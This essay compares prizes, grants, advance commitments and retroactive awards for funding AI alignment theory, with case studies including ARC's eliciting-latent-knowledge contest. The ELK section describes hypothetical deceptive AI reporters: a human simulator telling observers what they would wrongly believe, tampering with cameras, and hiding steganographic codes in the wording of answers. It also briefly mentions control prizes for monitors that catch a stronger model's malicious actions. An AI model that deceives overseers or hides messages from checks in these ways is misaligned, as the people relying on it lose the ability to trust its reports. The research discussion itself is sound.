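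The study is good evidence that long, forgiving funding can change what scientists do, but it can't show that forgiveness alone was responsible. Appointees also received generous budgets and considerable prestige, and the selectors may have seen promise that the records didn't show. The study also doesn't compare grants with prizes, since both groups received their money in advance. Its lesson for funders of alignment theory is mostly about how to design grants. A one-year grant with a report due at the end could push a theorist towards the familiar method, much as the short contracts in Manso's model do.

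### Grants for alignment theory in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads the Alignment Project, a global fund for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported the fund's launch in 2025 with backing from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release of February 2026, put the total at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the project's site, the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The original call, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, along with computing resources.

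A typical award could therefore pay a small team for a couple of years, which is longer than most prize competitors could support themselves. The call was open to fields from computer science to cognitive science, so theory competes with experimental work for the money. The advisory board includes Shafi Goldwasser, who works on the theory of cryptography and computation, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter. According to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, the first grants went to eight countries and the organisers planned a second round for the summer of 2026. In Maurer and Scotchmer's model, the prospect of further rounds gives the first grantees a reason to deliver.

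Private philanthropists also make grants in the field. Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds AI safety research both directly and through the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, invited proposals for technical AI safety research that year and expected to spend about $40 million. Most of the topics were experimental, but some were theoretical, such as using a network's internals to estimate the chance that it will do something rare and harmful.

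A theorist can also take a salaried job instead of a project grant, for example at Resolution, a new organisation for alignment theory. Maurer and Scotchmer point out that salaries are the older arrangement. Patrons from the Library of Alexandria to the courts that employed Kepler and Euler paid scholars to work on their own ideas, and governments did most of their research in-house until the Second World War. An employer sees the work every week, so it can tell much more easily than a grant-maker reading a report whether a theorist without results has been working. It can also support her through several failures without making her reapply. But one employer decides which approaches its staff pursue, while a researcher with a grant can apply elsewhere if her funder loses interest.

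### Safe topics and familiar names

Critics of grants doubt that panels can do what the informed panel does in the example. The legal scholar Price, in *Grants*, describes a conventional story in which grants may be the only feasible way to drive basic research, but a blunt one, partly because the officials who allocate them lack much of the relevant information. Expert reviewers know more, but they may be biased. They find it easier to judge an extension of work they already accept, and a well-known name seems to reassure them when the proposal leaves doubts. AI is also making persuasive proposals easier to write, which gives panels more reason to rely on names.

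Some evidence suggests that winning one grant makes it easier to win another. The blog Experimental History describes a study that compared scientists who narrowly won a postdoctoral grant with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups later published the same number of papers, but the winners were more likely to get a second grant, partly because the losers applied less often. If the papers are a fair measure, the first decision was close to random, and later panels treated it as a sign of quality. A prize judge who looks only at the solution wouldn't consider which grants a researcher had won or applied for.

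Funders can respond by making many small first grants to unknown people and larger ones to those who do well. Maurer and Scotchmer describe a NASA institute that did this for ideas about space propulsion, with up to $75,000 to explore an idea and up to $500,000 to validate it. Its director told audiences not to let a preoccupation with reality stifle their imagination. NASA took up one of the ideas, a magnetic sail pushed by the solar wind, for further development. Critics said that another rested on pseudoscience. A panel that funds adventurous ideas will fund some bad ones, but small first grants limit how much money it loses on them. Theorists need no apparatus, so a few months' pay may be enough for them to find out whether an idea is promising.

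The other standard objection is that the grantee owes nothing if the result never comes. In the example with the informed panel, the funder has a one-in-three chance of spending $250,000 and getting no solution. But a prize funder also pays for failed attempts, because the average payout has to cover their cost.

### How grants replaced prizes

Prizes were a common way to pay for basic research in the eighteenth century, and grants later took over. Historians of science have mostly attributed this to grants being better. Hanson suggests instead that the kinds of patron who prefer grants became more common.

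Hanson tested the idea on a historian's survey of 135 scientific societies of the eighteenth century. He counted prizes and medals as paying for results, and salaries, pensions and expeditions as paying for effort. Thirty-two societies paid only for results and five only for effort. All five received money from a government above the local level, such as a crown. Only five of the thirty-two relied solely on such governments. Hanson then fitted a statistical model to the data and used it to predict how societies would pay if funded by a large government without a single ruler, the typical patron of basic research today. For a fully scientific society that has one such patron and pays for effort, results or both, the model gives an 83% chance that it pays only for effort. With a single private patron instead, the chance is under 5%.

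Hanson argues that grants won out over prizes because they suit the people who hand out the money. The leaders of a scientific society had far more discretion over grants than over prizes with published terms and anonymous entries. In 1831 the founder of the British Association for the Advancement of Science planned prize competitions, but its leaders set up grants instead, and most of the money went repeatedly to the same ten insiders. In France, Baron Montyon's will endowed two large annual prizes in 1820, one for making industrial processes less unhealthy and one for improving medicine. The Paris Academy of Sciences got royal permission to depart from the will and spent the money on its journal, general awards for past work, and grants that it kept calling prizes to avoid legal challenges. KEI's *Robin Hanson on “Why Grants Won Over Prizes in Science”* (2007) summarizes a talk from that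 year in which Hanson added that scientists outside the establishment tended to favour prizes, while those with established reputations favoured grants.

The statistical evidence is thin. It depends heavily on five societies, and Hanson assumes in his model that patrons shaped how societies spent their money, though societies may also have attracted patrons who liked how they spent it. He acknowledges both limits. He also allows that grants might be better, and that large governments might choose them because they care more about the public interest. He claims only that history doesn't show that prizes failed.

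The model also fits alignment theory only in part. A national government leads the Alignment Project and pays by grant, as the model predicts. But Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences also rely mainly on grants, although they are private and can pay however they like. Hanson would have expected them to offer prizes. Scientific insiders' desire for discretion may still be part of the reason, since private funders also depend on experts for advice. A simpler explanation is that these funders think they know whom to back.

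Hanson's *Prizes versus Grants* quotes a New York Times article that accepts one good reason for the change from prizes to grants, which is that scientists increasingly had to buy expensive equipment and hire staff before they could discover anything. That reason is weaker for theorists, who mostly need time, though they still have to cover their living costs.

Grants may also remain dominant because they already are. *How has my thinking on prizes vs. grants evolved?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, includes a reader's observation that prizes had not taken off in the 2000s as people expected. The reader asked whether the best researchers choose grants and leave prizes to everyone else. If they do, a funder who offers a prize in a field with plenty of grants will see weaker entries than the example of the hundred researchers suggests, because the able five will already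 have accepted grants.

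## The case for combining them: advance commitments, retroactive awards and prizes that lead to jobs

A funder can combine grants and prizes by paying part of a researcher's costs in advance and adding a prize if she succeeds. In the example of the hundred researchers, suppose the funder gives every entrant $25,000, half the cost of an attempt, and asks for evidence of real work in return. The five able researchers then break even with a prize of about $186,000, instead of the $372,000 needed with a prize alone. The funder spends $250,000 on average either way, but the combination halves the amount of her own money each entrant risks. If researchers enter only when their expected winnings are twice their stake, the combination costs $375,000 on average, compared with $500,000 for the prize alone.

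The 95 researchers with a 1% chance of winning still stay out, because they would lose $25,000 of their own for that chance. But if the funder can't tell serious research from a few days of careless work, all 95 can profit by entering, which would cost the funder about $2.4 million.

Funders often combine prizes with grants. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes payment on delivery as a supplement to direct research funding. Delaney suggests combining the two for people who are too poor or too cautious to compete if a prize is the only funding. According to *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022), the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges give grants for proposals and, in some programmes, more money to grantees whose projects go well. The same report found no agreement among economists about when to prefer prizes to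 grants or patents, so a funder gets little help from theory in deciding how much of each to use.

### Paying by stages

A funder can also divide the reward into milestone payments, one for each stated step the researcher completes. Suppose a problem has two steps that cost $25,000 each to attempt. A researcher has a 50% chance of completing the first and, if she does, a 40% chance of completing the second. With one payment at the end, she needs $187,500 to break even on average, and she could lose $50,000. If the funder instead pays $50,000 for the first step and $62,500 for the second, she still breaks even on average, and the funder still spends an average of $37,500. But she can't lose more than $25,000, because the first payment covers the cost of both steps.

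A funder that pays for milestones has to be able to describe the first one, which should be worth something even if the second is never reached. If the Alignment Research Center had offered a milestone payment for a formal statement of its no-coincidence conjecture, it might have paid for the first version, which was worthless. A counterexample that rules out a whole class of training methods is a safer milestone, because other researchers can use it even if the next step fails.

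The awards that Delaney suggests for shared partial results have to make up for what a competitor loses by publishing. Suppose one of the five able researchers competing for the $500,000 prize proves a lemma that would raise each competitor's chance of a solution from 20% to 40%. Her expected winnings are about $134,000 if she keeps it secret and about $92,000 if she publishes it, so an award for sharing has to be worth at least $42,000 to her. Publishing would raise the chance that somebody solves the problem from 75% to 92%. Credit from colleagues may make up part of the $42,000, but awards of $500, like those for the matrix completion questions, would rarely be enough while a large prize was still open.

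### The pneumococcal vaccine

An advance market commitment is meant to solve a hold-up problem. A vaccine maker has to pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price. Once it has spent the money, buyers can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. The firm expects this, so it builds too small a factory or doesn't develop the vaccine at all. A donor who commits to a subsidy in advance gives the firm a reason to invest.

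In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The scheme opened in 2009 under GAVI, an alliance that supports vaccination in low-income countries. Firms competed for ten-year contracts to supply a vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. GAVI expected 73 countries to need 200 million doses a year. A firm that promised to supply a given share of those doses would receive the same share of the $1.5 billion, as a subsidy on its first sales. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, entitling them to $225 million each.

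Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, explain that the money had to depend on capacity. If the donors had simply added a subsidy to each dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

The product also has to meet a technical specification, and countries have to pay part of the price themselves. The copayment protects donors from funding a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. Kremer and his coauthors think this protection matters most for products that are still far off, because their characteristics are harder to predict. They also warn that firms will lobby for specifications that include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. Pneumococcus was a comparatively easy case, because a vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed and vaccines covering the strains in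 poor countries were in late trials.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were distributing the vaccine. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. Kremer and his coauthors estimate that more than 150 million children were immunised and about 700,000 lives saved. At the original price, vaccination cost about $83 per year of healthy life saved.

That is evidence for the vaccine, but much weaker evidence for the commitment. Kremer and his coauthors acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the commitment. Their best evidence is a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which GAVI supported in the same period without a commitment. Coverage in GAVI countries caught up with global coverage almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received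 the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had risen only as fast as that of rotavirus vaccine. However, this compares only two vaccines, which may differ in other ways. *Unjournal Evals*, The Unjournal's summary of public evaluations of the paper, notes that the paper did not go through full peer review and that its claims about value rest on rough calculations. The Unjournal also thinks there are obvious ways to test how robust the estimates are.

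Critics also argue that the vaccine was too expensive. Kudymowa and colleagues report one estimate of $4,722 per child saved, which is poor value by the standard of other vaccine programmes. Some activists argued that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and his coauthors reply that a donor should pay generously, because losing the vaccine would do far more harm than overpaying for it. They calculate that $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse, though this depends on what else the donors would do with the savings. But they admit that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

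For a funder of research, the most important criticism is that the scheme expanded the supply of vaccines that were nearly ready. Kudymowa and her coauthors point out that nobody has yet tested whether a commitment can bring about the research itself. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) find that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. If the product is still far from ready, for example, reserving money for later suppliers helps competition but weakens the incentive to be first.

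### A theorem has no factory

To apply the vaccine scheme to alignment theory, a funder would have to name a product, a buyer and a quantity. The most natural product is a training method, such as a way of training an honest reporter, because AI developers could use it many times. The buyer would be a company that trains models, and the quantity would be the number of models trained with the method. The funder might promise the inventors $100,000 for each of the first ten models whose developers used the method and paid $10,000 towards it.

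The developers would have little reason to pay, since anyone can use a published method for free. The inventors could keep it secret, but then other researchers couldn't look for its flaws. The developers' money would also be a poor sign of quality, because they have no test for a reporter like the clinical trials that show a health ministry whether a vaccine protects children. The human simulator also answers correctly whenever people can check, so the funder could end up subsidising ten models with dishonest reporters.

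A funder could make an advance commitment to pay $20,000 for each of the first 50 counterexamples to published methods. That would give the commitment a definite quantity, but theorists would send in the 50 that were easiest to find.

Theorists also have little use for the vaccine scheme's incentive to build factories, which is the part with the best evidence behind it. They do face hold-up, because a funder has no financial reason to pay for a theorem once it is public. But a binding promise of an ordinary prize protects them from that just as well as an advance commitment would.

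Computing hardware, which Delaney prefers as a subject for prizes, is a much better fit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, has argued for retrofitting data centres so that they can run trained models but not train new ones. Delaney suggests a commitment to buy a set number of devices for this purpose, or a prize for a prototype that meets cost and quality targets. A guaranteed order is useful because somebody has to manufacture these devices in bulk.

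Delaney puts AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, somewhere between hardware and alignment. A control prize could require a supervisor built on a weak model to catch a stated share of a stronger model's malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. For alignment itself, the closest he comes to suggesting a single large prize is perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment", paid if a varied panel of safety researchers agrees with great confidence that somebody has done it. He doesn't favour relying on that, because he expects progress to come in many small improvements.

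### Judging the work later

A funder who can't write a criterion for those improvements can promise to judge them afterwards. For eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the funder could wait three years and reward the method that critics had still not broken. The researcher needs income in the meantime, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, has proposed a way for investors to provide it.

Christiano proposes a tradable certificate of impact, which represents the credit for a piece of work. Suppose a theorist needs $50,000 for an attempt with a 20% chance of producing something that a funder would later buy for $500,000. Her certificate is worth $100,000 on average, so she can sell half of it to an investor for $50,000 and start work. If she fails, the investor bears the loss. Like a grant-maker, he chooses which work to fund, but he has a reason to choose well because he is risking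 his own money. But he can't judge her chances any better than a funder could, and he may want a large return for the risk. If he insists on doubling his money on average, she has to sell him the whole certificate and no longer gains financially from success.

Certificates may also lead investors to back risky projects that a careful grant-maker would refuse. A certificate's price can't fall below zero, so an investor profits if a project turns out well and loses only his stake if it does great harm. Some alignment theory carries this risk, because a better account of how networks learn can also help people build more powerful ones.

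Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, tried the idea on a small scale in 2015 by buying certificates for finished projects. Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, later let investors buy shares in projects before any funder had judged them. Small trials can show that people are willing to trade certificates, but not how investors would price a theorem whose value might take ten years to appear.

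Economists have looked for ways to let a market set such prices. *Prizes vs Patents* describes a scheme that Michael Kremer proposed in 1998, in which a government auctions a patent to learn what it is worth to private buyers. The government then pays the inventor that amount multiplied by a markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners, and puts the invention in the public domain. In a few randomly chosen cases, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead, so that people have a reason to bid honestly. A government can't auction a theorem this way, because nobody can own one. Investors could bid for a certificate, but their bids would reflect only what they expected the final funder to pay, so the price would still depend on that funder's judgement.

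A comment on Delaney's post proposes a "Rolling Hindsight" prize. For each of ten years, starting in 2027, a jury would award $10 million to whoever did most to make things go well in that year, or divide it among several projects. A new jury would judge the same year again each year until ten juries had judged it. The 100 awards would total $1 billion. Annual payments would start in year 2, peak at $100 million in year 11 and end in year 20.

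Repeated judging helps with work that is hard to value. A counterexample that looks minor after one year can win after seven, and one bad jury wastes at most $10 million of a given year's $100 million. Researchers also don't have to wait ten years for the first decision. But the ten decisions wouldn't be independent, since each jury would know what earlier juries had decided. Later juries may take an early award as a sign of quality, as grant panels seem to do with scientists who narrowly win their first grant.

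Juries would also have to decide what would have happened without each project. Kremer and his coauthors couldn't determine this for the vaccine commitment, even with a billion dollars of spending and a decade of sales data to study. Alignment work is harder to assess because nobody can observe a disaster that was prevented. A jury may reward whoever was most visible in a year when nothing went wrong. The proposal would also make theorists compete with diplomats, engineers and legislators, whose work is hard to compare with theirs.

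A funder could easily fix the last problem by running the same scheme for alignment theory alone, with awards of $100,000 and a total cost of $10 million. According to the comment, "the whole game" is picking the jurors and getting them to describe what they would count as success. This takes some of the same work as writing a criterion, though a juror's account of what she values can be much looser than a rule for deciding who has won.

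A simpler version is an annual award for the best work in the field. Austin, a commenter on the Delaney post, would like a "Nobel prize for ai safety", in which prestige would matter more than money. Kudymowa and her coauthors found better evidence for recognition prizes than for inducement prizes, including a study in which topics that won prizes afterwards attracted many more publications and new researchers. They also found that the size of the cash award is only weakly related to innovation, and that a small group of scientists has been winning a growing share of prizes.

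### A job as the reward

A prize can also lead to paid work. Often someone has to carry out the new idea, and the buyer could reward the innovator with that contract. The usual advice is to give the innovator cash and the contract to whoever can do the work most cheaply. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, show that this advice is right only if the buyer knows what the work costs each firm.

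In one model, an innovator works on an idea, and more effort makes a valuable idea more likely. The buyer sees the idea's value but not the effort. Several firms, including the innovator, could then carry out the idea, and each knows only its own cost, so whoever wins the contract makes a profit. The buyer can direct some of that profit to the innovator by favouring her slightly. This encourages research at almost no cost to the buyer, because a small bias changes the winner only when two firms have nearly equal costs, whereas each dollar of a cash prize costs the buyer a full dollar.

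How much to favour the innovator depends on

β(v) = λ · f_e(v|e) / f(v|e).

Here f(v|e) is the probability density of an idea of value v when the innovator's effort is e, and f_e is the rate at which that density changes with effort. λ measures how much the buyer gains from stronger incentives. β(v) is the benefit, through extra effort, of each dollar of profit that the innovator earns when her idea has value v. It is negative for poor ideas, because they suggest that she didn't try hard, and it rises with value.

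Suppose every firm's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. If β is 0.5, the innovator should get the contract unless a rival's cost is less than 75% of hers. If β is −0.5, the buyer should handicap her so that a rival wins with a cost up to 25% higher than hers. Once β reaches 1, she should win unless a rival could do the work for less than half her cost. The buyer should add cash only when β is above 1, because a dollar of cash then brings more than a dollar of benefit. If several innovators compete, the buyer shouldn't split the cash among them.

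Che and colleagues also consider ideas whose value nobody can write into an enforceable contract, as is usual in alignment theory. The buyer then can't vary its bias in awarding the follow-on contract according to the idea's value, so it should always favour the innovator and never handicap her. She is still rewarded only for good work, because the buyer goes ahead only if the idea turns out to be valuable enough. The buyer should add cash only after using the follow-on contract to reward her as fully as possible.

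In alignment theory, the follow-on contract would usually be a job developing the idea further. The job pays for years of work that a cash prize might not cover, and the employer has already seen what the person can do. This works only if an employer wants the work continued and can afford it, which won't be the case for every theorem.

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity, tried to recruit in this way. In September 2022, it offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme for building a mathematical theory of agents that could be used to prove that alignment methods work under stated assumptions. Entrants had just over a year to submit a hard and novel theorem, or an unexpected definition with many natural properties, on one of eight topics. The announcement named earlier results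 that would have qualified. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and four judges would each give every finalist a score from 0 to 4. To win, an entry needed a total of at least 12 out of 16.

ALTER would then consider the winners for a research post, without guaranteeing one. Kosoy said the main reason for the contest was hiring, and that one advantage was that it would identify people who could work with little guidance. The Alignment Research Center also hoped to find recruits through its ELK contest.

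ALTER received only one submission, which fell short of the standard, so it awarded no prize and hired nobody through the contest. One reader had written that he was far from good enough to contribute. An outsider would have needed months to learn the agenda before attempting a theorem, with no guarantee of a share of $50,000 or a job. Austin thinks supporters of prizes underestimate how much work it takes to find entrants, give them quick feedback and reduce what they lose by taking part. ALTER offered to comment on well-written proposals but promised no mentoring.

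Mentoring worked better for the same agenda. One of the scholars Kosoy taught in winter 2022 in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had a long-term position working on it by the following year, according to *Agent foundations track in MATS*. A separate American programme supported by ALTER also hired a researcher, Gergely Szucs, to continue the work. These are very small numbers, and a contest on a less specialised subject might have drawn more people. Austin recalls an essay competition run by the prediction-market company Manifold and the newsletter ChinaTalk, and he thinks the winner got a job as an editor afterwards.

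ALTER also offered to consider people for a job only if they won the prize. Che and his coauthors' results suggest setting a lower bar for the job than for the money. For example, ALTER could have offered a few months of paid work for a promising entry that scored 9 out of 16 and reserved the $50,000 for an exceptional theorem. This might not have helped the one person who entered, but it would have given others a better reason to try.

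An employer also needs money to hire the people it finds. Kosoy later planned a mentorship programme but cancelled it for that year for lack of funds, according to *Gauging interest for a learning-theoretic agenda mentorship*. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy also asked donors on Manifund for a year's salary and costs for a third researcher, but the request raised nothing.

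## Can a prize rule say what counts as a solution? The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for training methods that would elicit latent knowledge (ELK), meaning they would get an AI system to report honestly what it knows. It drew 197 entries, while the contest ALTER announced eight months later received one. Nobody could say what a solution to ELK would look like, so the center published the ways earlier proposals had failed and paid for new proposals that avoided them all.

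### A rule made of counterexamples

In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center listed features of a possible world that together would defeat every method it knew of. To win a prize, an entrant had to propose a way of training the reporter (the part of the system that answers questions) that would work in a world with all these features. An entrant could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted one another. A method that didn't solve ELK still qualified if the center needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

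Most features of the world that entrants had to assume make honest reporting take more computation. The AI's picture of events is far larger than any person's, and translating it into human terms can take any amount of computation. A person's reasoning is easy to imitate, so the human simulator, which outputs what a watching person would conclude, is simpler and faster than the direct translator, which reports what the AI knows. Favouring simple or fast reporters during training would therefore favour the human simulator. Collecting more evidence afterwards doesn't help either, because the AI can tamper with the cameras so thoroughly that no later check would reveal it.

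The center offered $5,000 for any proposal that cleared this bar, and $50,000 for one that it hadn't already considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat. It planned to pay amounts in between for promising ideas it had already considered, new counterexamples and anything else that clarified the problem. Someone who sent in several proposals would get at least the prize for the best one, but perhaps not much more.

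The center kept the final decision for itself and warned that the rules "aren't fully precise". To help entrants predict its decisions, it invited rough outlines and promised a short reply to each, saying, for example, that the idea qualified, that it might qualify if it dealt with a particular issue, or that it definitely didn't qualify. It also promised to answer questions in public, however basic.

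The requirements could get stricter during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, the center could publish the idea with a counterexample, and later entries would have to survive that too. This would keep the center from paying repeatedly for one idea, but someone who had worked on the idea for two weeks could learn the day before sending it in that it no longer qualified. The closing date was also uncertain at first. The center planned to judge entries until the end of January but said it might stop earlier or later depending on how many arrived. One reader replied that the chance of an early end made them hesitate to start. The center later set a deadline of February 15.

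The center also listed counterexamples to four earlier proposals, for which it paid $11,000 in all. David Dalrymple received $5,000, Ramana Kumar $3,000, John Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000.

Dalrymple thought part of his award belonged to Scott Viteri, because he estimated that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Viteri. He divided the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first, because his comment alone produces nothing. If he comes second, he adds half, because Dalrymple would have had half the chance without him. Viteri's average is a quarter, so Dalrymple suggested giving him 25% of the award, or $1,250, and believed that the center did so. Viteri had posted his comment before any prize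 was on offer, so it isn't evidence that people share ideas while competing for money. He later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

### One idea and two counterexamples

The most popular idea among the prizewinners was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI. The predictor, the network that forecasts what the cameras will show, holds its knowledge as a long list of numbers called activations. The reporter reads the activations and answers a set of questions in words. The second AI tries to guess the activations from these answers alone, and training rewards the reporter when the guess is good.

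This seems to favour honesty. Suppose a thief has put a screen in front of the camera. The direct translator's answers mention the screen, which helps the second AI guess the activations that represent it. The human simulator's answers contain only what a person could infer from the video, so the second AI guesses those activations badly.

The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could hide a code in its answers (steganography). "The diamond is in the vault" and "the vault contains the diamond" mean the same thing, but the reporter could use one wording when a certain activation is positive and the other when it is negative. With two wordings for each of 20 answers, it could distinguish about a million states. The second AI would learn the code and guess well, but a person reading the answers as ordinary English would still get only what a fooled observer believes. The reporter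 could hide more information in its answers to questions on which people are unsure, because it could give any answer to those.

The center thought a reporter could nearly always find such a channel, so the counterexample needed no new assumption about the world. A proposal that this counterexample defeated could earn only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

Other entrants tried to block the code by removing differences in wording, allowing only a few possible answers, or requiring the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. To defeat these versions, the center supposed that the reporter chooses one complete and consistent story among all those that fit the video, and encodes its information in the choice. The stories might differ, for example, in what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A designer could prevent that by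 asking only about the vault, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many facts about the vault open, including whether anyone tampered with the camera, and the reporter can use those.

A reporter might not be able to do this. It would have to work out which stories a person would find plausible and then pick one using a code that the second AI could read, which might take far too much computation. The center conceded that this might not be feasible in general and called its counterexample a substantive extra assumption. It therefore awarded prizes of at least $5,000 to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

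The difference between $1,000 and $5,000 thus depended on whether an assumption about an imaginary world was substantive. The center could explain its answer but couldn't have written it into the rules, because it hadn't yet seen the proposals.

### What the judges had to decide

Six other winners proposed limiting how many of the predictor's activations the reporter could use, hoping this would hurt the human simulator more than the direct translator. The center replied that predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than finding out what is true. It had already published a counterexample with the same structure against a related method. The center wrote that the two were "not technically the same counterexample", so it was ambiguous whether these proposals had forced a new one. It did not have to settle this, because most of the proposals had other ingredients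 that took a more complicated counterexample to defeat.

Under a literal reading of the rule, an entrant could take a method that already had a counterexample, change one part so that the counterexample no longer applied exactly, and claim $5,000. Complicated proposals would do best, because they are the hardest to defeat with a counterexample written for another method. The center's discretion was its only protection against this. But real progress can look the same, since the entrants who blocked the hidden code also did it by adding a part.

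The judges' standards changed during the contest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists seven awards, worth $70,000, for the 30 proposals that arrived by mid-January. The whole contest drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. If those seven are among the 32, about 23% of the early proposals won, compared with 15% of the later ones. Later entries may have been weaker, but the center acknowledged "slightly inconsistent standards" between the two halves and said it had no time to correct its mistakes. It had only two researchers when the contest opened. If each proposal took two hours to judge, the two researchers would have needed about five weeks of full-time work to judge them all, even splitting the proposals between them.

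A dispute over one proposal suggests that two hours may be too low an estimate. After the results, an entrant who had already won a prize argued that nobody had a counterexample to another of their ideas, which had earned an honourable mention. Most methods train a network to produce an answer from the AI's internal state. This proposal instead uses a network that generates the internal state that would go with a given question and answer. To answer a new question, one tries each possible answer and picks the one under which the AI's actual state is most likely.

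The entrant thought this would favour honesty, because the training penalises computation and an honest network would need less of it. Given the answer that the diamond is there, an honest network only has to generate a state that contains a diamond. A network that models people's beliefs must also generate the states in which a screen has fooled them.

An organiser had grouped the proposal with those that use a second AI, and realised several messages later that they had been discussing a different one of the entrant's submissions. The organiser agreed that this version looked more promising than the proposals that hidden codes defeat. They sketched a new counterexample, in which the network notices the tampering and stops assuming that the person answered correctly, but said that the sketch wasn't yet a formal description. Little money was at stake, because the entrant already had a prize.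 But a rule that depends on counterexamples needs somebody to check them, and in this case even the judge wasn't sure whether the counterexample worked.

The contest had one conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 in the first round, but he was ineligible because he sat on the center's board.

### What $274,000 bought

The center spent $250,000 on prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 each, and another $24,000 on 24 honourable mentions. That averages about $1,400 per proposal submitted, or roughly a week's pay at $72,000 a year.

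The center didn't get a solution and didn't pay the $50,000 prize. The only $20,000 award in the first round went to Sam Marks, who proposed penalising reporters that change their answers abruptly. In a series of thefts, the thief might raise a fake picture in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. At some point the picture goes up between two frames and nobody can see it happen. The thefts just before and just after that point are nearly identical, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. Marks's proposal would penalise this switch if similar events have similar activations. The center's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" changes the activations very little but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter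 would also have to change its answers abruptly.

After the results, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the original ELK report, said the center had mostly ruled out a simple trick that would solve the problem. He still put the chance of a full solution in the worst case at about one in three. One reader replied that the worst-case standard was a mistake. The reader argued that training data never determines what a network will learn, so a solution needs some assumption about the network's structure, and a rule that requires success for every possible network excludes such assumptions.

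The contest did better at showing which approaches fail. The published results cover about 90% of the submissions, with a counterexample for each family of ideas. One of the more useful families starts from the hope that a system trained to be honest while it is weak will stay honest as it gets stronger, because staying honest takes only small changes. The center thinks this hope is common among machine-learning researchers. Three of the winning entries proposed training a sequence of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors. The center replied that a stronger predictor may predict in a completely new way. For example, in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, one can predict the future by following each cell or by following "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. A reporter that can translate facts about cells can't yet translate facts about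 gliders, and imitating a person may be simpler than learning to translate the new facts.

The center had already thought of most of these approaches, though several submissions contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. It said that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Its list of winners credits 16 people or teams with variants of the idea about a second AI. Excluding Karnofsky, they received at least $75,000 in total. The center could have reduced the repetition by publishing the first-round ideas in January, but it withheld the summaries until after the deadline. Its two researchers could perhaps have written most of the map of approaches themselves in a few weeks. But they would not have learned that so many people, working separately, arrive at the same ideas, which is some evidence that no solution is easy to find.

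The center wanted new ideas, but it also described a major purpose of the contest as supporting people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute, and it hoped to hire some of them. Karnofsky, who publicly urged people to enter, warned that most would spend more than half their time working out the rules. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, an entrant who won nothing described spending a lot of time on dead ends but also picking up some basics of modern machine learning. Most of the 197 proposals won no money, so much of this learning was unpaid.

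At least two prizewinners later worked at the center. Jacob Hilton, who won one award in the first round and shared another, joined its theoretical research. Beth Barnes, who shared a prize, led its work on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which became the separate organisation METR. The contest probably doesn't deserve the credit for recruiting both, because they had worked at OpenAI, as Christiano had, and the center could have approached them without a contest. If it does, it cost $137,000 per recruit.

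By 2026, nobody had found a generally accepted solution to ELK in the worst case, and the center was concentrating on predicting a network's behaviour from its internals. In 2022, the center had set a higher standard for proposals that looked only at behaviour. Friedl and colleagues published an impossibility theorem in 2026 that supports that choice. A funder who reran the contest could reject, without looking for a counterexample, any purely behavioural method that meets the theorem's assumptions.

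### A $500 theorem

A bounty for a proof seems to avoid these difficulties, because a proof is either right or wrong. In 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof about natural latents, which are summaries of the world that two observers can expect to share. Suppose two people each roll the same biased die 500 times. Call their results X₁ and X₂, and call the die's exact bias Λ. The bias is a natural latent in the looser sense, which Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic, if three quantities are small:

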